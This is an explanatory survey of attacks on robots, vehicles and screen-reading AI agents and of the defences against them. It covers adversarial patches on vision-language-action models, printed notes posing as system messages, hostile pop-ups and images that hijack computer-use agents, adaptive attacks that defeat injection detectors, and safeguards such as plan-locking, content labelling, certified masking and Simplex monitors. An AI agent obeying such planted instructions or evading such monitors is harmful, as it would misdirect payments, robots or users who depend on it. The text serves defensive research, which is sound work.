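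*Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) provides more direct support for learning, because its detector outperformed cumulative-sum and other traditional tests on most measures, across different noise levels and attack strengths. The comparison mainly shows that learning can make better use of residuals, since the attacks varied in strength but were not designed to evade the detector. The detector still needs something to calculate those residuals, so it is as much an addition to a physics-based monitor as an alternative to one.

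A drone that learns by trial and error estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The detector in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* looks for sudden changes in those estimates, which an attacker controls less directly than the drone's observations. It caught slow drifts early that detectors monitoring the observations had missed. However, an attacker who knew about the reward estimates might try to keep them steady too.

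Panda and Guo (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks*, trained a neural network to generate attacks that evade a drone's intrusion detector. A second learned model was much better than Mahalanobis distance at distinguishing these attacks from inputs that were merely unfamiliar. The attacks were designed to evade the intrusion detector, so this result does not show that the second model would withstand attacks designed to evade it.

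Chen's *Survey of Detection Techniques for GPS Spoofing in Connected Vehicles* found that learned detectors are highly accurate but need extensive training data. Methods that combine several techniques or sensors were generally more robust. The survey also found no standard benchmark and large differences in performance between environments, so accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare.

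Evidence from robot arms is limited because *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* tested an attacker with full knowledge only against its own joint-position check, not against the learned detectors it used for comparison. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests adaptive attacks, but on a detector that checks a robot model's written reasoning instead of its sensor data. The detector's AUROC was 0.996 against an attack that replaced object names in that reasoning. It fell to 0.493, about the same as guessing, when the attacker put the expected names back in alongside the false ones. An attack that also matched the directions in the text to the robot's movements reduced it to 0.259, so the detector usually rated the attacked reasoning as less suspicious than the clean version.

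## What can be done when the sensor is right and the scene is the attack?

When someone stages the scene, every sensor works correctly, so the robot has to detect the deception from what the image means. It can compare the image with depth measurements, earlier images or a map, and it can refuse to follow instructions in text it sees. It can also cover parts of the image in turn and test whether its chosen action stays the same. The last method provides a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee is narrow and needs a lot of computing.

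The sensor's own protections can't stop an attack that is part of the scene. A printed pattern, a false sign, a written command and an image projected onto a wall all reach the camera as ordinary light, so no filter can separate them from the rest of the picture. Checks on LiDAR fingerprints and image signatures also pass, because the measurements are genuine. A motion monitor raises no alarm, because the robot moves exactly as its model commanded. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists road signs and flashlights among the physical signals that attackers have manipulated.

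### Patches against robot models

Most tests of patches on VLA models use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten robot-arm tasks. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, measured how often three models failed these tasks:

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.2% | 19.7% | 97.7% |
| π0 | 14.5% | 19.2% | 62.6% |

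Any unfamiliar object in view, including a random patch, makes the models perform worse, so only part of OpenVLA's collapse comes from the design of the attack.

An attacker does not need a copy of the target model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) created patches with OpenVLA and tested them on a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites. Its success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. Patches created with a version of OpenVLA trained on real-robot data lowered it only to 40.25%.

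Patches also work on real robots. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch in front of an arm running OpenVLA cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. The patch stood on a rigid support facing the camera, which favours the attacker. Simple image processing hardly helped in simulation, where the attack succeeded 81.0% of the time without a defence, 79.2% after JPEG compression and 80.2% after blurring.

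A detector that looks for strange, noisy patterns may not help much either, because attack patches can look like ordinary pictures. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used an image generator to create such patches. With full access to OpenVLA, the attacker made it fail every task. An attacker who could only submit images and observe the resulting actions still got failure rates of 79% to 86%. These rates include failures that the attack did not cause, since the failure rate was 23.5% without a patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in its place.

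### Depth, movement and other views

Depth measurements can expose a flat picture standing in for a solid object. Suppose someone projects an image of a pedestrian onto a wall 8 metres ahead of the delivery robot, sized to look 4 metres away. The LiDAR measures a flat surface at 8 metres.

A robot with a single camera can reach the same conclusion by moving. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so if the robot drives forward 2 metres, a real pedestrian would look 4/2 = 2 times as tall, but the projected one would look only 8/6 = 1.33 times as tall. An attacker could enlarge the projection as the robot approaches, but would have to track the robot closely, and the image would still be in the wrong place for a camera at a different angle.

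Daylight also limits projections, because a projector can only add light. On a sunny afternoon with 25,000 lux falling on a wall, a projector that adds 500 lux brightens it by 2%. Projections are therefore a bigger concern indoors and after dark.

None of this does much against a patch, because a patch is a flat sheet and also looks flat. The robot can't treat every flat sheet as suspect, since labels and posters are flat too. Changing the viewing angle doesn't reliably help, because attackers design patches to work despite such changes. Yin and Zhang, for instance, optimised theirs under random rotation, scaling and shifts. A second camera helps most when the patch is outside its view.

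### Traffic signs that cars remember

Commercial products can behave very differently from research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, for the 2025 NDSS symposium), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands. Each attack puts stickers on a real sign so that the car no longer recognises it. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public recognition models.

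The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign type tested. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the attacks between research models.

Both successful attacks were against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and each worked in all three runs. One of them had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. Neither worked against the car's recognition of speed-limit signs. Another attack had succeeded against an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in these tests. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against generalising from one product to another, which applies to good results as well as bad ones. Their own tests were limited to three runs per combination, at 5 mph and in sunshine.

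The researchers then showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. To their surprise, three of the four cars still reacted to the sign. These cars store a sign's type and position until they have passed it.

Memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has n separate chances to recognise a sign, and the attack deceives it each time with probability p, independently of the other times. The chances of success over the whole approach are:

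hiding a real sign: pⁿ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the attacker hides a real sign about once in a thousand attempts but gets a false one accepted 99.9% of the time. Consecutive images are not independent, so the true difference is probably smaller, though it can still be large. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks, originally reported as about 50% to 90%, fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the recognition model completely.

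Memory is a less convincing explanation for the results on the four cars, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the only car that any attack deceived had it. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their conclusion about false signs is based on calculation.

A designer could make memory safer by having the car obey a stop sign or a lower speed limit after one sighting, but require several sightings before it accepts a higher limit. A map adds another check. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera finds none, the car can stop anyway. An unmapped sign is harder to judge, because it may be a genuine sign put up for roadworks. Someone with a false sign could still slow the car down, and the map helps only if the car knows where it is, so a false GNSS position could undermine this check.

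### Training a model to ignore patches

VLA models choose each action by giving different weights to different parts of the image, a mechanism called attention. A successful patch draws attention away from the gripper and the object it should pick up. Yin and Zhang trained a copy of OpenVLA on patched images until its attention fell on the same places as the original model's did on clean images.

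The attackers then redesigned their patches with full access to the defended model, and the model failed 25.9% of its tasks, compared with 23.3% without a patch. An earlier defence, which also retrained the model on attacked images, failed 96.6% of the time against the same kind of attacker. In trials with a real robot arm, the new training raised success under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%. It adds no computing time once the robot is in use. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, but the redesigned patches used the same method as those in the training data, so an attacker with a different method might do better.

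Another approach repairs the image while the robot works. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for image regions that attract persistent attention not explained by the robot's own arm. It tries several edits on each region, keeps one that stops the region from holding the model's attention, and checks that edit again as the scene changes. Against one published attack, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 53%. Across four attacks, the success rate with the defence ranged from 38% to 55%. Each control step took 549 milliseconds, which allows fewer than two decisions a second.

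*Detect and Suppress* (2026) suppresses an attack-related feature inside the model when a detector raises an alarm. Gains on one model, SmolVLA, were modest, and normal performance declined. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* finds the region to mask by comparing the image with the robot's joint positions.

### Covering the image piece by piece

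All of those defences were tested against particular attacks, and a better attack might defeat them. Certified masking aims to protect against every possible pattern up to a stated size. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea from image classifiers to robot actions.

The defence starts with a fixed set of square masks, placed so that at least one of them completely covers any patch that is small enough. If the masks are M pixels wide and s pixels apart, a patch can begin at most s − 1 pixels after the edge of some mask. The largest patch that is sure to fit has width:

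P = M − s + 1

For example, masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide. The robot doesn't know where the patch is, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It covers the image with one mask, i, and computes an action Aᵢ.
2. It adds a second mask, j, and computes the action again, which gives Aᵢⱼ. It repeats this for every second mask.
3. If all of these actions are close enough to Aᵢ, it carries out Aᵢ and marks it as certified.
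4. If any of them differs too much, it starts again with another first mask.

One of the second masks must cover the patch, so the action computed with that mask is the same as it would have been without an attack. Since Aᵢ is close to all the double-masked actions, it must be close to that one. The argument makes no assumption about what the patch looks like, so it also holds against an adaptive attacker. It applies equally to a small written note.

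"Close enough" needs a definition because a robot's actions are continuous numbers, and covering a harmless part of the image changes them slightly. The test is:

d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ(Qᵢⱼ + ε)

Here d is the difference between the two actions, and ε is a tiny constant. Qᵢⱼ is the 95th percentile of that difference for this pair of masks in normal operation, and τ is a tolerance shared by all pairs. Lu, Peng and colleagues set τ so that up to half of normal episodes could fail to earn a certificate. A looser tolerance would certify more episodes but allow a certified action to differ more from the attack-free one.

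### What the certificate is worth

The guarantee is that each certified action lies within the tolerance of one the robot would have chosen with the patch covered. This ensures task success only under the separate assumption that the robot always completes the task when it stays within that tolerance. A mask can also hide something the robot needs, such as the handle of the cup it should grasp.

The limit is on the patch's size in the image, not its printed size. A patch 38 pixels wide at 2 metres is 76 pixels wide at 1 metre, so the guarantee can fail as the robot approaches. The guarantee also covers only one connected region in each camera view, so it would not hold for two patches far apart.

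In simulation, the defended models completed most tasks despite the attacks. The second percentage in each cell counts only successes in which the robot certified every action:

| Model | Patches: success / certified | Textures on objects: success / certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94% / 83% | 70% / 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% / 94% | 78% / 77% |
| π0 | 84% / 62% | 84% / 63% |
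| π0.5 | 91% / 77% | 95% / 89% |

Defending against patches seems to reduce task success only slightly. In Yin and Zhang's tests, OpenVLA-OFT normally completes about 97% of these tasks and π0 about 86%, although the two studies did not use identical conditions. Larger masks lowered success in Lu, Peng and colleagues' experiments, so protecting against larger patches would reduce it more.

A real robot running π0.5 succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch, 40% with a patch, and 60% with both the patch and the defence. Only 30% of trials were both successful and fully certified. Each condition had ten trials, so the improvement from 40% to 60% is a difference of two trials and could be chance.

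The amount of computation may be the bigger obstacle. With K masks, the robot first runs its model once on the plain image. It then needs another 1 + K runs if the first mask passes, and K + K² in the worst case. For an 8 × 8 grid of 64 masks, that is 66 to 4,161 runs per decision. If each run took 50 milliseconds and the robot did them in sequence, even the best case would take 3.3 seconds. Running many masked images in parallel would shorten the wait but require more hardware. Models that plan several movements at once make fewer decisions, so they would also need this check less often.

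When no mask passes, CertVLA carries out the most consistent action it found, but without a certificate, so an attacker may still influence that action. A stricter design could stop the robot instead, at the risk of leaving it stranded.

### Written commands and who is allowed to give them

Text in the scene poses a different problem, because the model may read it correctly and still do the wrong thing. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) added text to the images seen by LLaRA, an early VLA model. The text changed the failure rate only slightly on most tasks, while patches designed with full access to the model raised it to between 63% and 100%. General-purpose vision-language models, which many robots now use for planning, are more likely to follow such text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used misleading signs against systems for drone landing,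 driving and aerial tracking, and against a real robotic vehicle.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes beside fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, then asked three models where a robot should put an item. The notes produced the attacker's intended result 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that claimed authority, such as by posing as a system message, worked on all three. The 5,670 trials include ten nearly identical ones for each combination of photograph, command and model, and no robot acted on the models' answers.

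Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, asking it, in a separate call, whether the plan matches the original command, and masking the text. All three substantially reduced the attacks, but they may impair tasks that require reading labels, and the delivery robot has to read house numbers.

A better rule is that the robot can use text as information but not follow it as instructions. The delivery robot could use a separate reader that returns only a house number or "none". A written instruction to go elsewhere would then not reach the planner. This works only if the reader and planner are separate, since an end-to-end VLA model receives the whole image, including any written instructions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) goes further and assumes that an attacker may fully influence the planner, so something outside the planner has to approve its actions.

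### Filtering text for camera-based assistants

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested written commands on 12 models, using more than 200 photographs taken with smart glasses. Some of the commands were to give the wrong direction to an exit or to describe stairs as flat ground, which could injure a blind user. Distance mattered most, with attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B working 67% of the time from 1 metre and 29% from 2.5 metres. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

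Their main defence, TaCo-Guard, finds the text in an image and passes it to a small language model, which scores how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The filter blurs any text that scores above 0.7 and leaves the rest readable. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded before and after filtering:

| Model | Wrong exit direction | Hazard described as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 12% | 100% → 15% |
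| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% → 8% | 100% → 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% → 0% | 88% → 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% → 12% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 62% → 23% |

These are large improvements, but the samples appear to be small. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each is based on about 26 photographs. No successes in 26 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 11%.

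A second defence works inside the model, pulling unusual image features back towards those of the filtered picture. It reduced wrong directions from 35% to 8% on one model and from 4% to 0% on another. It relies on TaCo-Guard to filter the picture, so it is likely to miss any text that TaCo-Guard misses.

All of these results are for known attacks. Li and colleagues did not test notes written to get past their filter, and they call both defences prototypes. Samarakoon and colleagues tested their defences on the same 20 notes they used for the attacks. We therefore don't know how well these defences work against an adaptive attacker, and TaCo-Guard has some obvious weak points. The assistant may be able to read text that the filter's text detector misses. The scorer is a language model that reads the attacker's words, so a note could target the scorer as well as the assistant. Hostile text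 on a computer screen raises the same difficulty.

A false exit sign is even harder to defend against because it contains no instruction. It looks like a genuine sign, so a filter that removed it would also remove genuine ones. The assistant could only find the error by comparing the sign with a floor plan or with other signs in the building.

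## How can agents that read screens be protected?

An agent that operates a computer usually takes a screenshot, passes it to a vision-language model, and clicks or types according to the model's output. The screenshot is the agent's sensor, and an attacker can use it to mislead the agent in two ways. Another program can alter or replace the image, or change the screen after the screenshot is taken but before the agent acts. The screenshot can also be accurate but show a web page, advertisement or picture designed to steer the agent.

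Operating systems offer some protection against false captures. The strongest defence against true captures is to finalise the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. This stops hostile text from adding new actions, but false information can still corrupt the planned ones.

### When another program changes the picture

Operating systems already use sandboxing to stop one app from changing another's memory. Android requires the user's permission before an app can draw over other apps, and lets an app ignore touches while another window covers it. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), a study of third-party agents on Android, reports that iOS gives apps no comparable way to draw over each other.

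These protections don't address the delay between an agent's screenshot and its click. The model takes several seconds to study the screenshot, and the screen can change in that time. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) cites a gap of about 4 to 15 seconds on Android and finds a similar one on desktop computers. In its tests, a window that appeared during the gap and covered the whole screen intercepted the agent's click. When a small banner appeared in the corner instead, the agent still clicked its intended target. *Mind the Gap* (2026) concludes that sandboxing and permissions are insufficient against this kind of attack on Android.

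A second screenshot just before the click would expose most changes to the screen, though a short gap would remain between the screenshot and the click. The operating system could close this gap by delivering the click only if the same program still owned the window where the click would land. It could also tell the agent which program drew each window. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* reports that Android currently gives third-party agents no trusted way to distinguish a genuine system dialog from an imitation. The attacks in that study require a malicious app on the device, so installing only vetted apps also reduces the risk.

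### A picture that takes over the agent

No operating-system check will help if the hostile image is a genuine part of the screen. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) subtly altered a picture so that agents that saw it ran a program of the attacker's choosing. They tested agents built on Llama 3.2 Vision models in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that operate Windows. The altered area filled about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post.

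A picture designed for one request and one screen worked every time with that pair, but never on a different screen. Pictures designed for 12 requests and 12 screens also worked on requests and screens held back for testing. They worked every time when the model always produced its most likely output, and 75% to 90% of the time when its output varied at random. When the agent came across them partway through a longer task, the pictures worked on unfamiliar screens 38% to 67% of the time.

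The attack required access to the model's internal parameters, and a picture designed for three Llama models failed on a fourth. Models with private parameters should therefore be harder to attack this way, but one picture on a popular website could still reach many agents that share an open model.

Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate check that receives the user's request and the proposed action but not the screenshot, so what is on the screen can't influence it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by hiding untrusted content from the model that chooses the actions.

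### Fixing the plan before reading the screen

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice on the screen. With CaMeL, the agent would work as follows:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. The program reads the supplier's name and the amount, finds the supplier among the user's saved payees, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program.
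3. When the program needs information from the invoice, the interpreter gives the invoice to a second, isolated model. This model returns the name and the amount but has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as "the account number must come from the saved payees".

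If the invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to email the user's customer list to a stranger, no email is sent, because the program has no email step. If someone has changed the account number on the invoice, the policy prevents the agent from using the changed number.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. But *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule about the whole run, such as "every payment must eventually appear in the accounts".

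Passing work between agents creates another weakness. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent put text from a database into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as the user's own, so a command planted in the database added an email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when it protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with separate channels. Separating the channels reduced task success, but only modestly with the strongest models.

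### When the amount is false

Suppose the supplier is genuine, but someone has changed the amount on the invoice from £480 to £4,800. The isolated model reads the number correctly, and the interpreter tags it as coming from the invoice. The policy has to allow amounts from invoices, or the agent could never pay one. The agent therefore overpays by £4,320, even though every step worked as designed.

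Separating instructions from data doesn't help here, because the false amount is not an instruction. A digital signature might not help either, since it establishes only where data came from, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes.

The agent needs an independent source for the payment amount, such as the original purchase order. It could also ask the user to approve the payment, but that works only if the user remembers the agreed price or looks it up.

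### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

Each tool in AgentDojo has a clear function, such as sending email. On a screen, the same click can log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer. The planning model also has to prepare for screens it will never see.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program in advance with branches for many possibilities. The program has the isolated model describe the screen, checks a guess such as "a cookie banner is visible", and follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo.

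The researchers tested the approach on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks:

| Agent | Tasks tested | Solved without CaMeL, one attempt | Solved with CaMeL, one attempt | Solved with CaMeL, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 339 | 60 | 51 | 77 (three attempts) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 109 | 31 | 62 (five attempts) |

Foerster and colleagues report that, with CaMeL, large models retain up to 57% of their performance and small ones gain up to 19%. Both figures compare several attempts by the protected agent with one attempt by the unprotected agent. With one attempt each, UI-TARS solved 15% fewer tasks with CaMeL, and Claude solved 72% fewer. This comparison is biased against Claude because it leaves out every task that Claude failed without CaMeL, some of which it might have solved with CaMeL.

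Allowing several attempts also helps less with a payment than on a benchmark, because a failed attempt may already have sent the money. But the planner's ability mattered more than which model read the screen, and the planners tested were models from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The protection added fairly little overhead, using 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text and image data that models process) as the unprotected agent.

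Locking the agent's plan prevents new actions, but an attacker can still influence which planned action the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". Most browsing plans include a step that closes cookie banners, so the researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent clicked the fake banner and landed on the attacker's site.

Stealing money through an advertisement would be harder. The user's task would already have to include a payment, and the attacker would have to falsify at least two readings consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. An attacker who controls the invoice needs to falsify only the amount.

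### Comparing the pixels with the page's structure

A web page also has a structure that programs can read, which lists its elements with their text and positions. Screen readers for blind users rely on a simplified version called the accessibility tree. An agent can check its reading of the screenshot against this structure. If the supposed cookie banner lies inside an element labelled "Advertisement", the agent should not click it.

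Foerster and colleagues added this check to their system. The check caught 6 of 10 attacks that used ordinary image advertisements, but it also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, each attempted up to five times.

The check works only if the attacker controls the picture but not the structure. Some advertising formats let the advertiser supply HTML, the code that produces both the pixels and the structure. In those advertisements, the fake banner appeared as a cookie banner in both, and the check failed. As a further check, a second vision-language model examined the screenshot and caught 5 of 10 of these attacks. An image with specially altered pixels evaded both checks. The samples are small, but the first check clearly failed because the advertiser controlled both the pixels and the structure, so neither could independently confirm the other.

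### Labelling who wrote each part of a page

An agent could check who wrote each part of the page instead of comparing two descriptions. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relies on website operators to label the elements of their pages. A shop would mark its own prices as trusted and its customers' reviews as untrusted. The agent sees a placeholder instead of untrusted text. It can use or reveal the hidden value, but the user must then approve any consequential action that the value could affect. If the invoice were labelled as untrusted, SPIDES would require the user's approval before the agent paid the £4,800.

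The tests used 28 linked websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To test the worst case, Zverev and colleagues let the attacker dictate the output of any model that had read untrusted content. SPIDES blocked every attack with all five models tested. It completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the tasks, depending on the model, with an average of 1.84 approval requests per completed task.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar system. It also hides untrusted content from the agent, but an isolated model extracts structured values from that content, and the agent can act on them. In the same tests, 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks succeeded, because false data could still influence the agent's actions.

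SPIDES's perfect score depends on correct labels and on a simulated user who never approved a harmful request. The system also reads the accessibility tree instead of screenshots, so it would need another source of labels for a scanned invoice or a desktop program. Labels can also spread too far. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes "label explosion", in which each result inherits the labels of everything that contributed to it, until every value carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish one value from another.

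### Detectors of hostile instructions

A trained detector needs no labels from website operators, and it can work on screenshots alone. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains a prompt injection, an instruction planted to redirect an agent. More than 80% of the injections came from real websites.

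The researchers trained two small detectors on part of this collection and tested them on the rest. The screenshot detector found about 93% of the injections and wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean pages. The text detector did better when it read HTML, finding about 98% of the injections and wrongly flagging 1.4% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training for the task, found about 97% of the injections in HTML but wrongly flagged 14.3% of clean pages.

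Even a 6.1% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that visits many pages. If the errors were independent, an agent that visited 20 clean pages would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. The detection rates may also be inflated. An existing classifier and a set of text patterns selected the candidate pages from real websites, so the benchmark lacks real injections that both missed.

Detectors that read different forms of a page miss different attacks. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), text detectors missed almost all hostile pop-ups, while GPT-4o found 75% of them in screenshots. There is also good reason to run detection as a separate step, since Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model recognised it in a separate detection test.

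Defences face a much harder test when attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences of language models by adapting their attacks to each one. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to screenshots and agents' proposed actions. Their pop-ups showed ordinary messages, such as a request to sign in again, but the buttons led to a harmful page or download. The destination appeared only in the HTML.

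The adaptive attacker had up to ten tries to improve each pop-up. The table shows how often an agent that saw only screenshots downloaded the file, typed into the false sign-in page or granted the permission before the defence intervened:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3% | 78.3% |
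| DeAction, which compares each action with the task | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the agent's prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% |

*SnapGuard* (2026) had the best result against the fixed attack, but largely because the attack pages happened to be visually plain. Nearly all its alarms came from a test of how visually complex the page was. The attacker could make the pages more complex and keep the same attack.

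Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The retrained version stopped all the original attacks, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the agent that used only screenshots, and to 76.7% for one that also read page elements. The false alarms are understandable, because a genuine sign-in request can look exactly like a fake one. They report no adaptive attack on the retrained version.

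The agent in these tests ran on a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so an agent with a stronger model might resist more of the pop-ups. A plan fixed in advance would probably stop the fake sign-in page, since a task such as finding the cheapest television needs no password. It might not stop the download, which takes only one click on a button that looks like part of the plan.

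## What limits the harm when a false reading gets through?

A false reading does less harm if something other than the main model limits what the agent can do. An agent that reads £4,800 on an altered £480 invoice can overpay by at most £20 if the bank refuses any payment above £500 without separate approval. A robot needs physical equivalents, such as a monitor that brakes in time and motors that cannot exceed a set speed. These limits work only if they don't rely on the reading the attacker falsified. If a limit stops the robot, an attacker can also trigger it deliberately.

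### A simple controller in reserve

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will always drive safely, but engineers can prove it, under stated assumptions, for a simple braking program. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, uses both. The capable controller drives while a simple monitor checks that the braking program could still prevent an accident. The monitor hands over control before that stops being true. For an obstacle at distance d, the capable controller may continue only while:

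d > vL + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the robot's speed, L is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. The margin m covers measurement error and the distance the robot travels before the next check.

Suppose the delivery robot moves at 2 m/s, its brakes take half a second to act, and it then slows at 1 m/s². It travels 1 metre before the brakes act and 2 metres while braking. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can cover another 0.2 metres between checks, and the distance reading may be 0.1 metres too long. The monitor therefore has to take over 3.3 metres from the obstacle. A designer who forgot the delay would set the limit at 2.3 metres, and the robot would hit the obstacle.

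The calculation assumes that the obstacle stands still. A pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s would cover another 3.75 metres in the 2.5 seconds it takes to stop.

### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to cars that fail to detect an obstacle. It cites official reports on four fatal crashes in which automated driving software missed or ignored something in the vehicle's path. In one, the software changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the pedestrian.

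The main system, Apollo, uses neural networks to recognise objects. The monitor compares neighbouring LiDAR points and treats a change in slope of more than 10 degrees as the start of an obstacle, without identifying what the obstacle is. If it finds an obstacle in the car's path that Apollo has missed, it brakes.

Because this rule is simple geometry, the researchers could calculate how far away it is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. If D is that distance minus a safety margin, the highest safe speed is:

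v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the calculated safe speed was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. These figures imply a D of only about 21 metres, although the simulated LiDAR had a range of 100 metres. The delay looks optimistic, since the monitor's worst measured computing times add up to 0.048 seconds, but using that figure lowers the safe speed only to about 17.4 m/s.

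Bansal and colleagues tested the detection rule on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 163 as missed. After inspecting them, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into pieces, and concluded that there were no real misses. However, they were evaluating their own algorithm, and they had excluded obstacles within about 7 metres because the roof LiDAR couldn't detect the ground in front of them.

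In 2,400 simulations, some with the obstacle deleted from Apollo's output, the car's results below 17.71 m/s matched those of an ideal car that braked from the first moment. Above that speed, it crashed more often than the ideal car.

Bansal and colleagues considered only accidental faults and excluded LiDAR spoofing. But the monitor's response doesn't depend on why Apollo missed the obstacle, so it should also help against a patch that hides a parked car from a camera model, provided the LiDAR data is reliable. A flood of false laser pulses would make the data unreliable, and a very dark or mirror-like surface can too. The researchers also estimate that haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and fog to a hundredth.

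The monitor also stops intervening once Apollo detects the obstacle, even if Apollo then drives into it. It therefore doesn't help if a misleading sign causes a model to ignore a pedestrian it has correctly detected.

### Barrier functions and independent stops

A control barrier function corrects commands gradually instead of switching controllers. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

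dh/dt ≥ −αh

The closer the robot is to danger, the more slowly it may approach, and the positive number α sets how cautious it is. If h is the distance to the kerb and α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 4 metres away and at 0.5 m/s from 1 metre away. At the kerb, it may not move forward at all. The filter chooses the allowed command closest to the model's original command, so it leaves most commands unchanged. The robot must also be able to slow down as fast as the rule requires, which in this example is at most 1 m/s².

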